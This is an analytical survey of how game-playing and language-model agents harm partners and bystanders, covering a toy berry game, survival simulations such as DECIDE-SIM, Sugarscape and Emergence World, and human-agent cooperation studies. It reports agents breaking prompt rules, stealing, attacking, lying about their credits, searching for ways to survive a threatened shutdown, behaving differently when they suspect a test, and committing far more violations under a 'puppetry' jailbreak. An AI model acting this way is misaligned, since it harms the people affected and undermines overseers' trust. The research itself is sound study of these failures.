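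This protection is easy to lose, as small changes to the game show:

| Version of the game | Agent's berries with peace | Agent's berries with a shove | Partner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner tends the bushes for 20 rounds | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| The game ends after round 5 | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| The agent waits until round 16 to shove | 100 | 115 | 25 |
| A replacement arrives in round 6 and tends the bushes | 100 | 115 | 100 |
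| A machine tends the bushes | 100 | 160 | 100 |

When the game stops after round 5, the agent never sees the crop fail. In any game shorter than 10 rounds, shoving at the start gets the agent more berries than picking in peace, and at exactly 10 rounds it gets 50 either way. A longer game helps only in part, because an agent that can tell which round it is can wait to shove until near the end. In the 20-round game, it does best to pick in peace for 15 rounds and shove its partner in round 16, because the bushes will then last until the game ends.

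Traveller had the same weakness. Some ships carried drop tanks, fuel tanks that a ship could throw away to gain speed. Lenat notes that this might strand the ship, but only after the battle was over. He expected the 1983 rules to abolish the tanks. Under Housman's draft, only ships that could still leave for another star counted in deciding who had won, so being stranded after the battle could affect the result. The designer of the berry game could similarly reward the agent for the condition of the bushes after the last round.

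Discounting can lead an agent to shove despite a delayed loss, even in a long game. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, peace is worth about 64 berries to the agent at the start of the 20 rounds and an immediate shove about 53. If γ is 0.8, peace is worth about 25 and the shove about 30, because the agent gives little weight to the poor harvests that follow. The two are equal when γ is about 0.885. In Gathering, agents that cared more about the future attacked more because the gain from an attack came later. Here the loss comes later, so caring more about the future makes a shove less attractive.

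If a game replaces agents that die, an agent can kill a partner and a new one can take over the partner's work. PolyWorld can do this automatically early in a run, creating new creatures when deaths take the population below a set minimum. This keeps the world from emptying before the creatures can sustain themselves, but it also lets them keep killing one another without running out of neighbours. A designer who wants agents to depend on one another would have to switch replacement off, or at least make newcomers slow to arrive and less useful at first.

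### Protection only for useful partners

The last row of the table shows where this remedy fails. The agent left its partner alone because it needed the partner to tend the bushes. Once a machine does that work, the agent has the same reason to shove as in the original game, even though the partner still loses 100 berries. The same would happen if the partner became too ill to tend the bushes, or if the agent learned to tend them itself.

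Under the richer model, the agent has a good reason to keep a useful partner in the game but no reason to leave it enough to eat. Suppose the agent can push ahead each round and pick 8 berries before its partner gets the remaining 2. Over 20 rounds, the agent collects 160 berries, while the partner goes on tending and gets 40 instead of 100.

*Gossip Agents* describes agents in Harvest that had a similar incentive. They kept the apples from running out by shutting rivals out of the game, and Harvest's rules made it worthwhile to do both.

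A richer model of the game world is still worth having when the agent really depends on its partner. But it cannot replace valuing the partner, which requires a reward or constraint that accounts for what happens to the partner even when the partner is not useful to the agent.

### Knowing which costs to add

The size of an omitted cost matters as well as its presence. In the berry game, an agent that shoves at the start gets 40 berries before the crop fails, so if neglected bushes still bear 4 berries a round, the shove breaks even. If they bear 2 a round, the partner is safe from an early shove, and if they bear 6, the agent gets 130 berries by shoving. A designer who knows that tending matters but misjudges how much neglected bushes bear can therefore train the wrong behaviour.

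A designer can check fairly simply whether a game world conserves something like energy. PolyWorld tracks the food energy entering and leaving the world and plots the difference as a fraction of the total, which should approach zero if energy is conserved. A persistent gap means that something is creating or destroying energy, but it doesn't show which rule is at fault. One candidate is PolyWorld's optional minimum for the food value of a dead creature, which could make a starved body worth more than the energy it had left. This kind of check would not reveal that partners in the berry game forget attacks, because the world does not have to conserve memory.

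Careful analysis by the designers may not be enough either. Traveller's designers had built a detailed mathematical model of the game and concluded from it that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's 96 smaller ships easily beat fleets of that kind. Lenat thought that a hundred-page model of the real world was "bound to be incomplete". In the passage Koster quotes, he says the gaps had gone unnoticed because human players filled them with realistic answers, which Eurisko did not know enough about the world to do. Human playtesters may miss an omission for the same reason, if it would never occur to them to sink their own ships.

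## How do language-model agents treat people when a game tells them to survive or earn?

Unlike Eurisko, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can fill many of the gaps in a game's rules. For example, it can infer that a crew dies when its ship blows up, even if the rules don't say so. Since 2025, researchers have put such models into survival games where they have chances to hurt others. Some models almost never took those chances, while others took them on most turns, even when their survival didn't depend on it. The potential victims in all of these experiments were programs or characters described in a prompt.

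### Instructions in place of training

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends a language model a description of its situation and carries out the action the model writes back. The description, called a prompt, usually includes the rules and a goal, such as surviving for 13 turns. Unlike the agents in Gathering, which learn from their scores, the model does not change as it plays.

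A language-model agent's behavior in the game therefore depends on its prompt and its earlier training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which contains many examples of both theft and generosity, and then train it to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Suppose a designer prompts such an agent to pick as many berries as possible and mentions that it can shove its partner. The agent could work out that shoving would get it 160 berries instead of 100 and shove in the first round, without ever having tried it. It could also leave the partner alone, although the prompt contains no instruction to do so. Two language models with the same prompt may behave quite differently.

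The cause of a shove is harder to find when the agent is a language model than when it is a reinforcement learner. The designer of a reinforcement learner can look at the reward, but a language model's shove may come from the goal, another sentence in the prompt, or training that another company finished months earlier.

### More than survival requires

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested 11 language models in a game called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of the same model play together for 13 turns. Each loses 1 unit of power a turn and shuts down for good if it runs out. An agent can go to a shared battery and draw 0.5 to 5 units at a time, or go to a power grid and take 10. The grid never runs out, but according to the prompt, it supplies "human hospitals and homes", and using it is forbidden because doing so directly harms people. Agents can also give each other power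 if they meet at a discussion table.

The simulation contains no humans, and no hospital loses electricity when an agent taps the grid. The program only adds 10 units to the agent's power and 1 to a count of violations that every agent can see. The agent faces no consequences later. As with shoving in the berry game, there is no penalty for the harm, and only the wording of the prompt discourages it.

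An agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole game. In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. In the other two versions, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units, enough to last without the battery. Mohammadi and Yavari ran each version ten times with each model, making up 330 of the study's 570 runs. The table gives the average number of times the four agents together tapped the grid, for eight of the models.

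| Model | Start with 30 units | Start with 15 | Start with 10 (scarce) | Agents surviving scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
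| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

Mohammadi and Yavari describe three types of behaviour. The "ethical" models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, almost never tapped the grid. "Exploitative" models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, tapped it heavily in every version. "Context-dependent" models tapped it more when power was short. Qwen-2.5-72B is the clearest case, with its taps rising from 19.7 to 31.3.

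The types overlap, since Qwen also counts as exploitative, and some models fit none of them, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which tapped about five times regardless of the supply. Mohammadi and Yavari call the six models that did not respond significantly to scarcity "principled", including GPT-4o-mini, which broke the rule six to eight times a run.

Scarcity explains only part of the harm. In the scarce version, one tap per agent, four in all, would be enough to get everyone through, even if the agents ignored the battery. Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents tapped 36 times, spending 69 percent of their turns on power that they mostly could not use. When they started with 30 units, more than twice what they needed, they still tapped about 25 times. In Gathering, by contrast, attacks became rare when plentiful apples removed the reason to attack.

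Bad arithmetic may be partly responsible. In one log, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 16 units on turn 5 describes its power as "dangerously low", although at most nine turns remained. The game may also have encouraged the mistake, because the program adds a crisis warning to an agent's prompt whenever its power drops below 5 units, even if the game will end in two turns.

### Harm to the other agents

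Under scarcity, the models that left the grid alone lost more than half of their agents, although the battery held exactly enough power for all four. The total power collected shows that the agents emptied the battery, so some must have drawn more than 2.5 units and left too little for others. The agents' prompt included the fact that a larger share would leave less for the rest. These models spared the hospitals in the scenario, but their agents took power that their partners needed to survive. Mohammadi and Yavari's measure of transgressions omits this harm because it counts only power taken from the grid.

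Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested harm between agents more directly. They adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Their basic prompt sets no goal but describes the rules. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent without energy dies. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt lists no penalty for attacking, and an agent can attack and move in the same step, much as the berry agent can shove and still pick.

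In the harshest trials, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed put could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other immediately, but it would die either way.

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without the number of trials, but their figures are consistent with six trials per condition. For example, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.83 gifts of energy with a standard deviation of 6.94, which matches one trial with 17 gifts and five with none. If there were six trials, GPT-4o's attack rate of 83.3 percent corresponds to five of them.

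| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed an order to cross lethal poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the prompt told a single agent to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison. Masumori and Ikegami take both tests as evidence of survival instincts that models pick up from human writing. But if these models have something like a survival instinct, it doesn't predict which of them will kill. GPT-4o usually protected itself in both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed in half its trials but walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided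 the poison and never attacked.

Their suggestion that larger models are more aggressive is also weak, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy to the other agent in five of its six Sugarscape trials, but the same version never gave power away in DECIDE-SIM. Giving was much easier in Sugarscape, where it took one extra line in a reply. In DECIDE-SIM, both agents first had to walk to the discussion table, which used up turns and power. A model's generosity in one survival game is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

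### Robots that starved with food left

Most of the harm in DECIDE-SIM happened when agents were in no danger, so it is weak evidence of what they would do in real need. In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to create such need by limiting food. A robot, its owner and another resident are trapped in a town with 15 units of food each and no further supplies. The model under test controls the robot, and GPT-4o by default controls both humans. Each agent needs three one-unit meals a day. It loses a point of health for each missed meal and dies at zero. The prompt describes the robot as a loyal servant, makes avoiding death its top priority and mentions that it is able to rob or steal.

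Chen and colleagues had a language model search the logs for wrongdoing, using categories adapted from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures for testing how agents behave. Over three runs per model, DeepSeek-R1's robot averaged 4.33 violations per run, DeepSeek-V3's 0.67 and o4-mini's 0.33. GPT-4o's robot committed none.

The kinds of violation matter more than the totals. Of DeepSeek-R1's 4.33 violations, 3.67 were spying and the rest were deception. The robot stole nothing and injured nobody. One entry the classifier marked as spying describes a robot watching a human for chances to get extra food.

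The robots also died with most of their food uneaten. Fifteen units cover five days of full meals, but GPT-4o's robot died after two days with 12 units left, and DeepSeek-R1's died after 3.33 days with 8.33 left. The simulated humans left food behind too. These agents died because they failed to eat, so the runs cannot show how the models behave when food runs out. Chen and colleagues suggest that unethical conduct may have helped robots live longer. But DeepSeek-R1's robot took no food from anyone, and it probably outlived GPT-4o's because it ate about 7 units of its own food, while GPT-4o's ate 3.

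In later runs, the program automatically fed any starving robot that had food. The robots then lived for six or seven days, and the classifier found no violations by any of the four models, including DeepSeek-R1.

A smaller test provides better evidence about the effect of need. Chen and colleagues gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other resident 100, and asked the model only for a plan for the first day. The classifier found 36 violations in ten plans from DeepSeek-R1, including 17 thefts. It found two thefts in o4-mini's plans and no violations in DeepSeek-V3's. The models did not carry out their plans, and a model that plans a theft may not go through with it.

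### Guilt as a line in the prompt

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to reduce the harm. They took two of the models that tapped the grid most, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-2.5-72B, and gave each agent two simulated hormone levels, which change its prompt but not the language model itself. Cortisol jumps by 10 when the agent taps the grid, then falls by 1 a turn. While it is high, the program adds a line to the prompt about a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to put things right. Endorphin rises when the agent gives or receives power or spends time at the discussion table, and the program adds a line about satisfaction.

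Under scarcity, adding the guilt and satisfaction lines together cut the share of turns that Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents spent tapping from 69 percent to about 15, and Qwen's from 60 to 13. The guilt line accounted for nearly all of Gemini's drop. The rate was 17 percent with that line alone and 64 percent with the satisfaction line alone. Agents that had tapped began to apologise and invite the others to talk. One tried to give power away but couldn't because it was in the wrong room.

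Mohammadi and Yavari tested whether a plain instruction could replace the simulated hormones. In the prompt, they told agents from the start that tapping makes them feel guilty and that sharing makes them feel connected. They conclude that this works far less well than the simulated hormones, citing Qwen's results under scarcity. Their full results, shown in the table as average taps per run, are more mixed.

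| Model and supply | No addition | Instructions from the start | Signals | Signals and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 units | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15 units | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, 30 units | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, 15 units | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, scarce | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

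With 30 units, both models tapped less under the plain instructions than under the signals. In three of the other four rows, the two methods gave equal or nearly equal results. In the fourth, Qwen under scarcity tapped far less under the signals (6.9 taps) than under the plain instructions (20.8).

The version with memory, which keeps a record of each tap and the guilt that followed, did better than the instructions in five of six rows. But it also gives the agent more text about its past behaviour, and Mohammadi and Yavari did not test the plain instructions with a similar record added. The instructions led to more sharing than the signals without memory in all six rows. With 30 units, Qwen's agents made 19.4 power transfers per run under the instructions and 1.0 under the signals without memory.

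Mohammadi and Yavari also object to the instructions because agents that know about the guilt in advance sometimes plan around it, tapping now and intending to make amends later. A signal that arrives only after the tap is harder to plan for, at least the first time, but it cannot prevent that first tap, which would already have cut power to a real hospital. Under scarcity, Qwen's four agents with signals and memory made 3.9 taps a run, or about one each.

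### How much the wording changes

Other changes of wording had effects at least as large. Chen and colleagues tried a "puppetry attack", a prompt designed to override a model's safety training, on four models whose robots had committed no violations in the runs with automatic feeding. With the attack, the robots committed between 181 and 244 violations each. GPT-4o, which had looked the most restrained, committed the most. In the test with no food for the robot, a prompt asking for ethical behaviour removed every violation from DeepSeek-R1's plans. Results varied far more between the best and worst prompts for one model than between models given the same prompt.

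When Masumori and Ikegami changed one sentence of the prompt to tell each agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials, down from five of six under the original prompt. They infer that the attacks under the original prompt may reflect a real survival instinct rather than a strategy for winning a game.

Six trials per condition are too few to support this conclusion. If telling the model it was a game made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would still appear by chance about 8% of the time, and chance is a more likely explanation because GPT-4o's drop was the largest among eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials under both prompts. The results table shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half its trials under the original prompt and in none when told it was a game, but the paper's discussion section reverses the two results.

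The direction of the effect is also surprising. One might expect a model that took the victim for a game character to attack more freely, since nobody would really die. Perhaps the word "player" suggested fair play, or "simulation" suggested that someone was watching. The study doesn't test either explanation.

### Two weeks in a shared town

The survival games described so far are short, and most of the models in them date from 2024 or early 2025. The company Emergence AI has since run newer models for much longer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns in which ten agents live for 15 days. Each agent has a job, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and has to earn energy by acting. An agent dies if its energy runs out, and the others can vote to remove it. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents have tools for stealing,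 punching and burning down buildings.

Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models. Emergence AI's web report, *Emergence World* (2026), gives the number of crimes. Akkil and colleagues add the number of deceptions they could confirm from the towns' records.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
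| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |

A need to survive does not explain these numbers well. All ten Gemini agents survived the 15 days, and they were still committing crimes at the end. Akkil and colleagues break down the crimes in the mixed town by agent, though they count 237 and the web report counts 352. Only 24 of the 237 were thefts. The rest were violence and arson, which brought the offender no obvious gain. An agent rewarded in training for its own energy would have little reason to punch anyone unless the punch gained it energy later. In this respect, the Gemini agents resemble the models in Gallego's experiment that wrote combat routines of little use.

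A low crime count does not always show restraint. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to stay alive, and all ten died within a week. Claude's agents committed no crimes despite having many chances, and they were active throughout, casting 332 votes on 58 proposals.

Akkil and colleagues found 18 deceptions in the Claude town, cases in which an agent's claims didn't match the records. In nearly all of them, an agent pleaded for credits, claiming that it had none and was about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The researchers excluded 11 other cases that the agents had declared to be experiments. Grok's agents deceived at a similar rate, roughly once a day across the town, but had less time to do so because they died out in about four days. The Gemini town lasted as long as Claude's and had only 5 deceptions,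 although the search for them there relied on another Gemini model and may have missed some.

Lying for credits is closer to the berry game than punching is. The liar gains what the other agent gives up, and loses nothing unless someone checks. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench around a similar incentive. An agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is money. An agent that keeps a 3-dollar refund it owes a customer is 3 dollars ahead, unless the simulation makes the customer complain or shop elsewhere. Real businesses face those consequences, so a simulation without them would reward cheating for the same reason that early PolyWorld rewarded cannibalism. When the game includes rival agents, misleading them can raise an agent's score in the same way.

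Emergence AI also argues that agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. According to its web report, Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. But the two Claude agents there committed only 3 violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Grok's agents changed more, and they behaved better in the mixed town, where violations made up 0.4 percent of their actions, compared with 4.6 percent in their own town. This is consistent with agents influencing one another, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents. The company ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but it published detailed figures for only one run of each.

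In September 2026 the company released a second experiment, which Barkley (2026) describes in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. Seven towns ran for 16 days while the researchers introduced phishing attacks and false information. In one town, agents believed a false claim from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The cause differs from the others in this section. Voting to remove someone was a legal move and the voters were acting on bad information, so an agent that gave full weight to its neighbours' welfare could make the same mistake.

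According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация* (2026), the models were newer and included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The report adds that the Grok town again ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The researchers also falsely told agents that lawmakers were about to shut down their world, and the agents looked for ways to survive.

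### Whether the model takes the harm to be real

A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better because someone is judging it, or worse because nobody will be hurt. Some of these agents showed signs of recognising their situation. Emergence AI reports that a Gemini agent called Mira began testing whether its posts on the town's billboard could influence the humans running the experiment. Masumori and Ikegami told some of their agents that they were in a simulation, and the effect varied by model.

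A model could easily guess that DECIDE-SIM is a test, because the prompt forbids tapping the grid, explains that doing so harms people in hospitals and labels it a major ethical violation. A model could leave the grid alone because it gives weight to those people, or because it has learned to avoid whatever a prompt labels unethical. A model that taps the grid may be willing to harm people, or may treat the hospitals as part of a story. In a real control room, a model willing to harm people would be dangerous. One that tapped the grid only because it thought the hospitals were fictional might not be, but it would do the same damage if it mistook the control room for a story too.

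Ten runs per condition are enough to show that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku behave differently in DECIDE-SIM (36 taps against 0.1), but more runs would not explain why. Every version of the prompt mentions the hospitals, so it would help to add one in which the grid is still forbidden but supplies nobody. If Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped that grid just as often, the warning about the hospitals had made no difference to it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku started tapping, its restraint in the original game was a response to the people in the text and not just to the rule.

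## What do human partners lose when an agent is trained only to win, or to help one person?

Real people who played with trained agents suffered mild harm. They lost points, small sums of money, enjoyment and the feeling of being part of a team. They generally preferred agents that took their interests into account, in one case even though the team seemed to win slightly less often. The worse harms in this section, such as being walled into a corridor or threatened, happened to simulated people or in a thought experiment.

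### Taking a partner's coins

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play a game called Coins with trained agents. Two players of different colours walk around a small room where coins of both colours keep appearing. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. An agent that counts only its own points gains from every coin it takes, including those that make its partner lose points.

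The researchers built four agents. Two were selfish, and two were prosocial, meaning they were trained to give their partner's reward the same weight as their own. One agent of each kind played as well as it could, and a module made the other clumsy by replacing half of its chosen actions.

The agents trained by playing with each other. The selfish ones quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone. The pair's combined score stayed around zero because a coin of the player's own colour adds 1 to it, a coin of the partner's colour subtracts 1, and the two are equally common. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they avoided their partner's coins, and the combined score rose.

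In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds each and earned 10 cents a point. When an agent took one of their coins, they lost 2 points, which cost them 20 cents. They rated each agent's warmth and competence and compared the agents in pairs. The second study, with 99 people, added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people each played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

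In the first two studies, people preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably partly because it took fewer of their coins. That may not fully explain the preference, because people slightly favoured agents that seemed less competent even when the analysis controlled for their own scores. In the third study, competence didn't significantly affect whether people played again, but each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would.

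In all three studies, people's impressions of an agent predicted whether they chose to play with it again better than their scores did. This evidence is weakened by the fact that someone who has just rated an agent as cold is likely to say they don't want to play with it again. But people still preferred prosocial agents in the second study, where a selfish agent could only deprive them of a gain. One participant in the first study wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent and wanting to erase it from the game. Others felt guilty about taking points from a prosocial one.

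### Teammates that only want to win

Teammates win or lose together, but an agent trained only to win can still work against its human partner, because people also play for other reasons. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings, a five-a-side battle game, what they wanted from a match. More of them chose a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score, which rates an individual's performance, than chose winning. They also wanted to take part in fights, collect resources and have highlights, such as killing several enemies in quick succession.

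An agent called Wukong, which earlier researchers had trained to win, had no reason to leave resources for a human teammate. In one match it competed with its teammate for a monster that yields resources, and the teammate got nothing.

The simplest remedy is to add the human's success at these goals to the agent's reward. Gao and colleagues tried this in simulation, with a program imitating a human player. The agent followed its partner around for the whole game, and the team won far less often. They attribute this to the agent receiving credit for things the human would have achieved anyway.

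Their own method therefore estimates what the human would have achieved without special help. In the first stage, the imitation human plays with ordinary Wukong agents, and a neural network learns to predict its future success from each situation. This prediction is the baseline. In the second stage, the agent trains on its usual reward plus a signal based on the human's gain:

gain = what the human achieves with the new agent − what the baseline predicts

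If the baseline is 10, the gain is 3 when the human achieves 13 and 0 when the human achieves 10 while the agent stands by. The method compares each gain with the average positive gain in that situation, so only better-than-usual help counts in the agent's favour. Half of the training games had no imitation human, which helped the agents keep their ability to win.

It is not clear why this works so much better than the simple remedy. In the standard theory of this type of training, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. The baseline and the average gain are both such numbers in the published pseudocode, so the improvement may come from steadier training rather than a different goal.

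The same 30 people then played 20 matches each, with four agents as teammates. Half of the people ranked in the top 1 percent of players and half in the top 30 percent. The people did not know which type of agent they had.

| Players | Teammates | Matches won | MVP score | Highlights per match | Experience (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Wukong | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 3.06 |
| Top 1% | Retrained agents | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 4.22 |
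| Top 30% | Wukong | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 2.40 |
| Top 30% | Retrained agents | 30% | 9.10 | 0.75 | 4.01 |

Players enjoyed the retrained agents much more, although they won less often with them. The percentages fit 150 matches per row of the results table, which would mean that the stronger players won 78 matches with the original agents and 70 with the retrained ones, while the others won 51 and 45. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulation, where each agent played 10,000 games, and it fell further when the researchers gave the human's goals more weight. Retraining therefore probably lowers the win rate, though it is uncertain by how much with real players. Gao and colleagues also built a version that helps the human only when the team looks likely to win, with a threshold that can be set to suit the player.

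Some of Wukong's low ratings may also reflect disappointed expectations, because the instructions told every player that the agents would help with individual goals. The strongest players rated the experience with Wukong no worse than playing with human teammates, which was defined as about a 3 on the scale. The others rated it lower, and one player commented that its agents left them "feeling isolated and undervalued".

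### The same score with a worse partner

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players share one score, see each other's cards but not their own, and can give each other a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played with two agents, one following hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, the players found the trained agent unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

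A larger experiment suggests that the trouble came from how that agent played rather than from reinforcement learning itself. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people, and some of the trained agents were among the best liked. The joint score was again only weakly correlated with how people rated their partner (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). Players could press a button when a move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent's information already showed that the card could not be played.

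Researchers are developing better ways to ask people about such experiences. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) tests questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people. Of these, 94 played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a trained one.

### Team spirit

An earlier project made agents care about their teammates by changing how they split the reward. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a character, and a setting called team spirit, written τ, determined how much of their reward they shared:

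reward = (1 − τ) × own score + τ × team's average score

When τ is 0, each character is rewarded only for its own score, and when τ is 1, all five receive the same reward. If one character scores 10 points and the others score none, the team's average is 2, so at τ = 0.5 the scorer receives 6 and each teammate receives 1. OpenAI kept τ lower early in training because a character learns basic skills faster when its reward depends mostly on its own actions.

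In the berry game, a shove gains the agent 60 berries and changes the pair's average by −20, so with team spirit τ the agent's reward changes by 60 − 80τ. Shoving increases the agent's reward whenever τ is below 0.75, so moderate team spirit would make the shove less attractive without stopping it.

Team spirit shares only the rewards that the score counts. In training, all of OpenAI Five's teammates were copies of the same program, with no goals beyond the score. The human players in Honor of Kings also wanted highlights, and sharing the reward for winning would not have given them more. Berner and colleagues also subtracted the opposing team's reward, so the agents were still rewarded for hurting opponents, as they should be in a competitive game.

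### How much the players could lose

People took part in the Coins, Honor of Kings and Hanabi studies, and the stakes were low. Coins players could lose 20 cents at a time. Honor of Kings players received 2 dollars for each win on top of their fee, so a drop in win rate from 52 to 46.7 percent would cost them about 11 cents a match. They could also stop whenever they liked.

In the simulations described earlier, agents killed one another or took power that supposedly belonged to hospitals. Agents did less harm in the human studies, but ethics reviewers had approved those studies, and the games gave agents no way to do anything worse than waste a player's time, points or patience. The milder harm is therefore not evidence that agents are gentler with people. The selfish Coins agents, which had trained only with other programs, took coins from human players just as they had from those programs.

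### Helping one person and trapping another

The agents described so far harmed or neglected their own partners. An agent can also serve its partner well while hurting someone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) study this with three programs: an assistant, a user it helps and a bystander it doesn't help.

The assistant tries to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state they end up in:

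E(s) = max I(actions; later state | present state s)

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. Suppose a person can step in four directions, each reliably leading to a different square. If you know the direction, you know which of the four squares the person will reach, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If boxes block all four sides, every choice leads to the same place, and empowerment is 0. Since the assistant doesn't know how the user will act, Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by assuming the user moves at random.

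This objective appeals to designers because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the user wants, and so can't guess wrong. The assistant gives the user more options, but the objective doesn't include anyone else's.

In the main example, the user starts in a corner, hemmed in by boxes, and the bystander starts near a narrow hallway. Each earns a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. They can stand on the star together, so neither needs the other to fail. The experiment then runs as follows:

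1. The user and the bystander learn to reach the star while the assistant moves at random.
2. The researchers freeze what those two have learned and train the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment.
3. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which gives the user more room.
4. The box now blocks the hallway and traps the bystander, whose empowerment and reward both fall.
5. The assistant could pull the box back, but it leaves it there.

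According to Yang and colleagues, stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The harm therefore doesn't benefit the user, which makes it more like the broken vase than the shove. The assistant has no reason to avoid the harm because its reward leaves out the bystander.

In another version, closer to the shove, the assistant has no body and can freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose. Freezing probably helps the user because players can't walk through each other, so a moving bystander can get in the user's way and make the results of the user's moves less certain.

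The researchers also moved the key and the star to create 110 versions of the hallway game, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box across. These figures don't show how common the problem would be elsewhere, because every version had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Yang and colleagues designed the layout by hand and note that the effect needs a bottleneck of some kind. Three other measures of the user's options, including a simple count of reachable squares, produced the same harm in the example games.

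They then trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across the 106 versions, this greatly reduced the harm. The bystander's empowerment rose in about half and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less than with an assistant that served the user alone. In the original layout, both the user and the bystander did better than with an assistant that moved at random.

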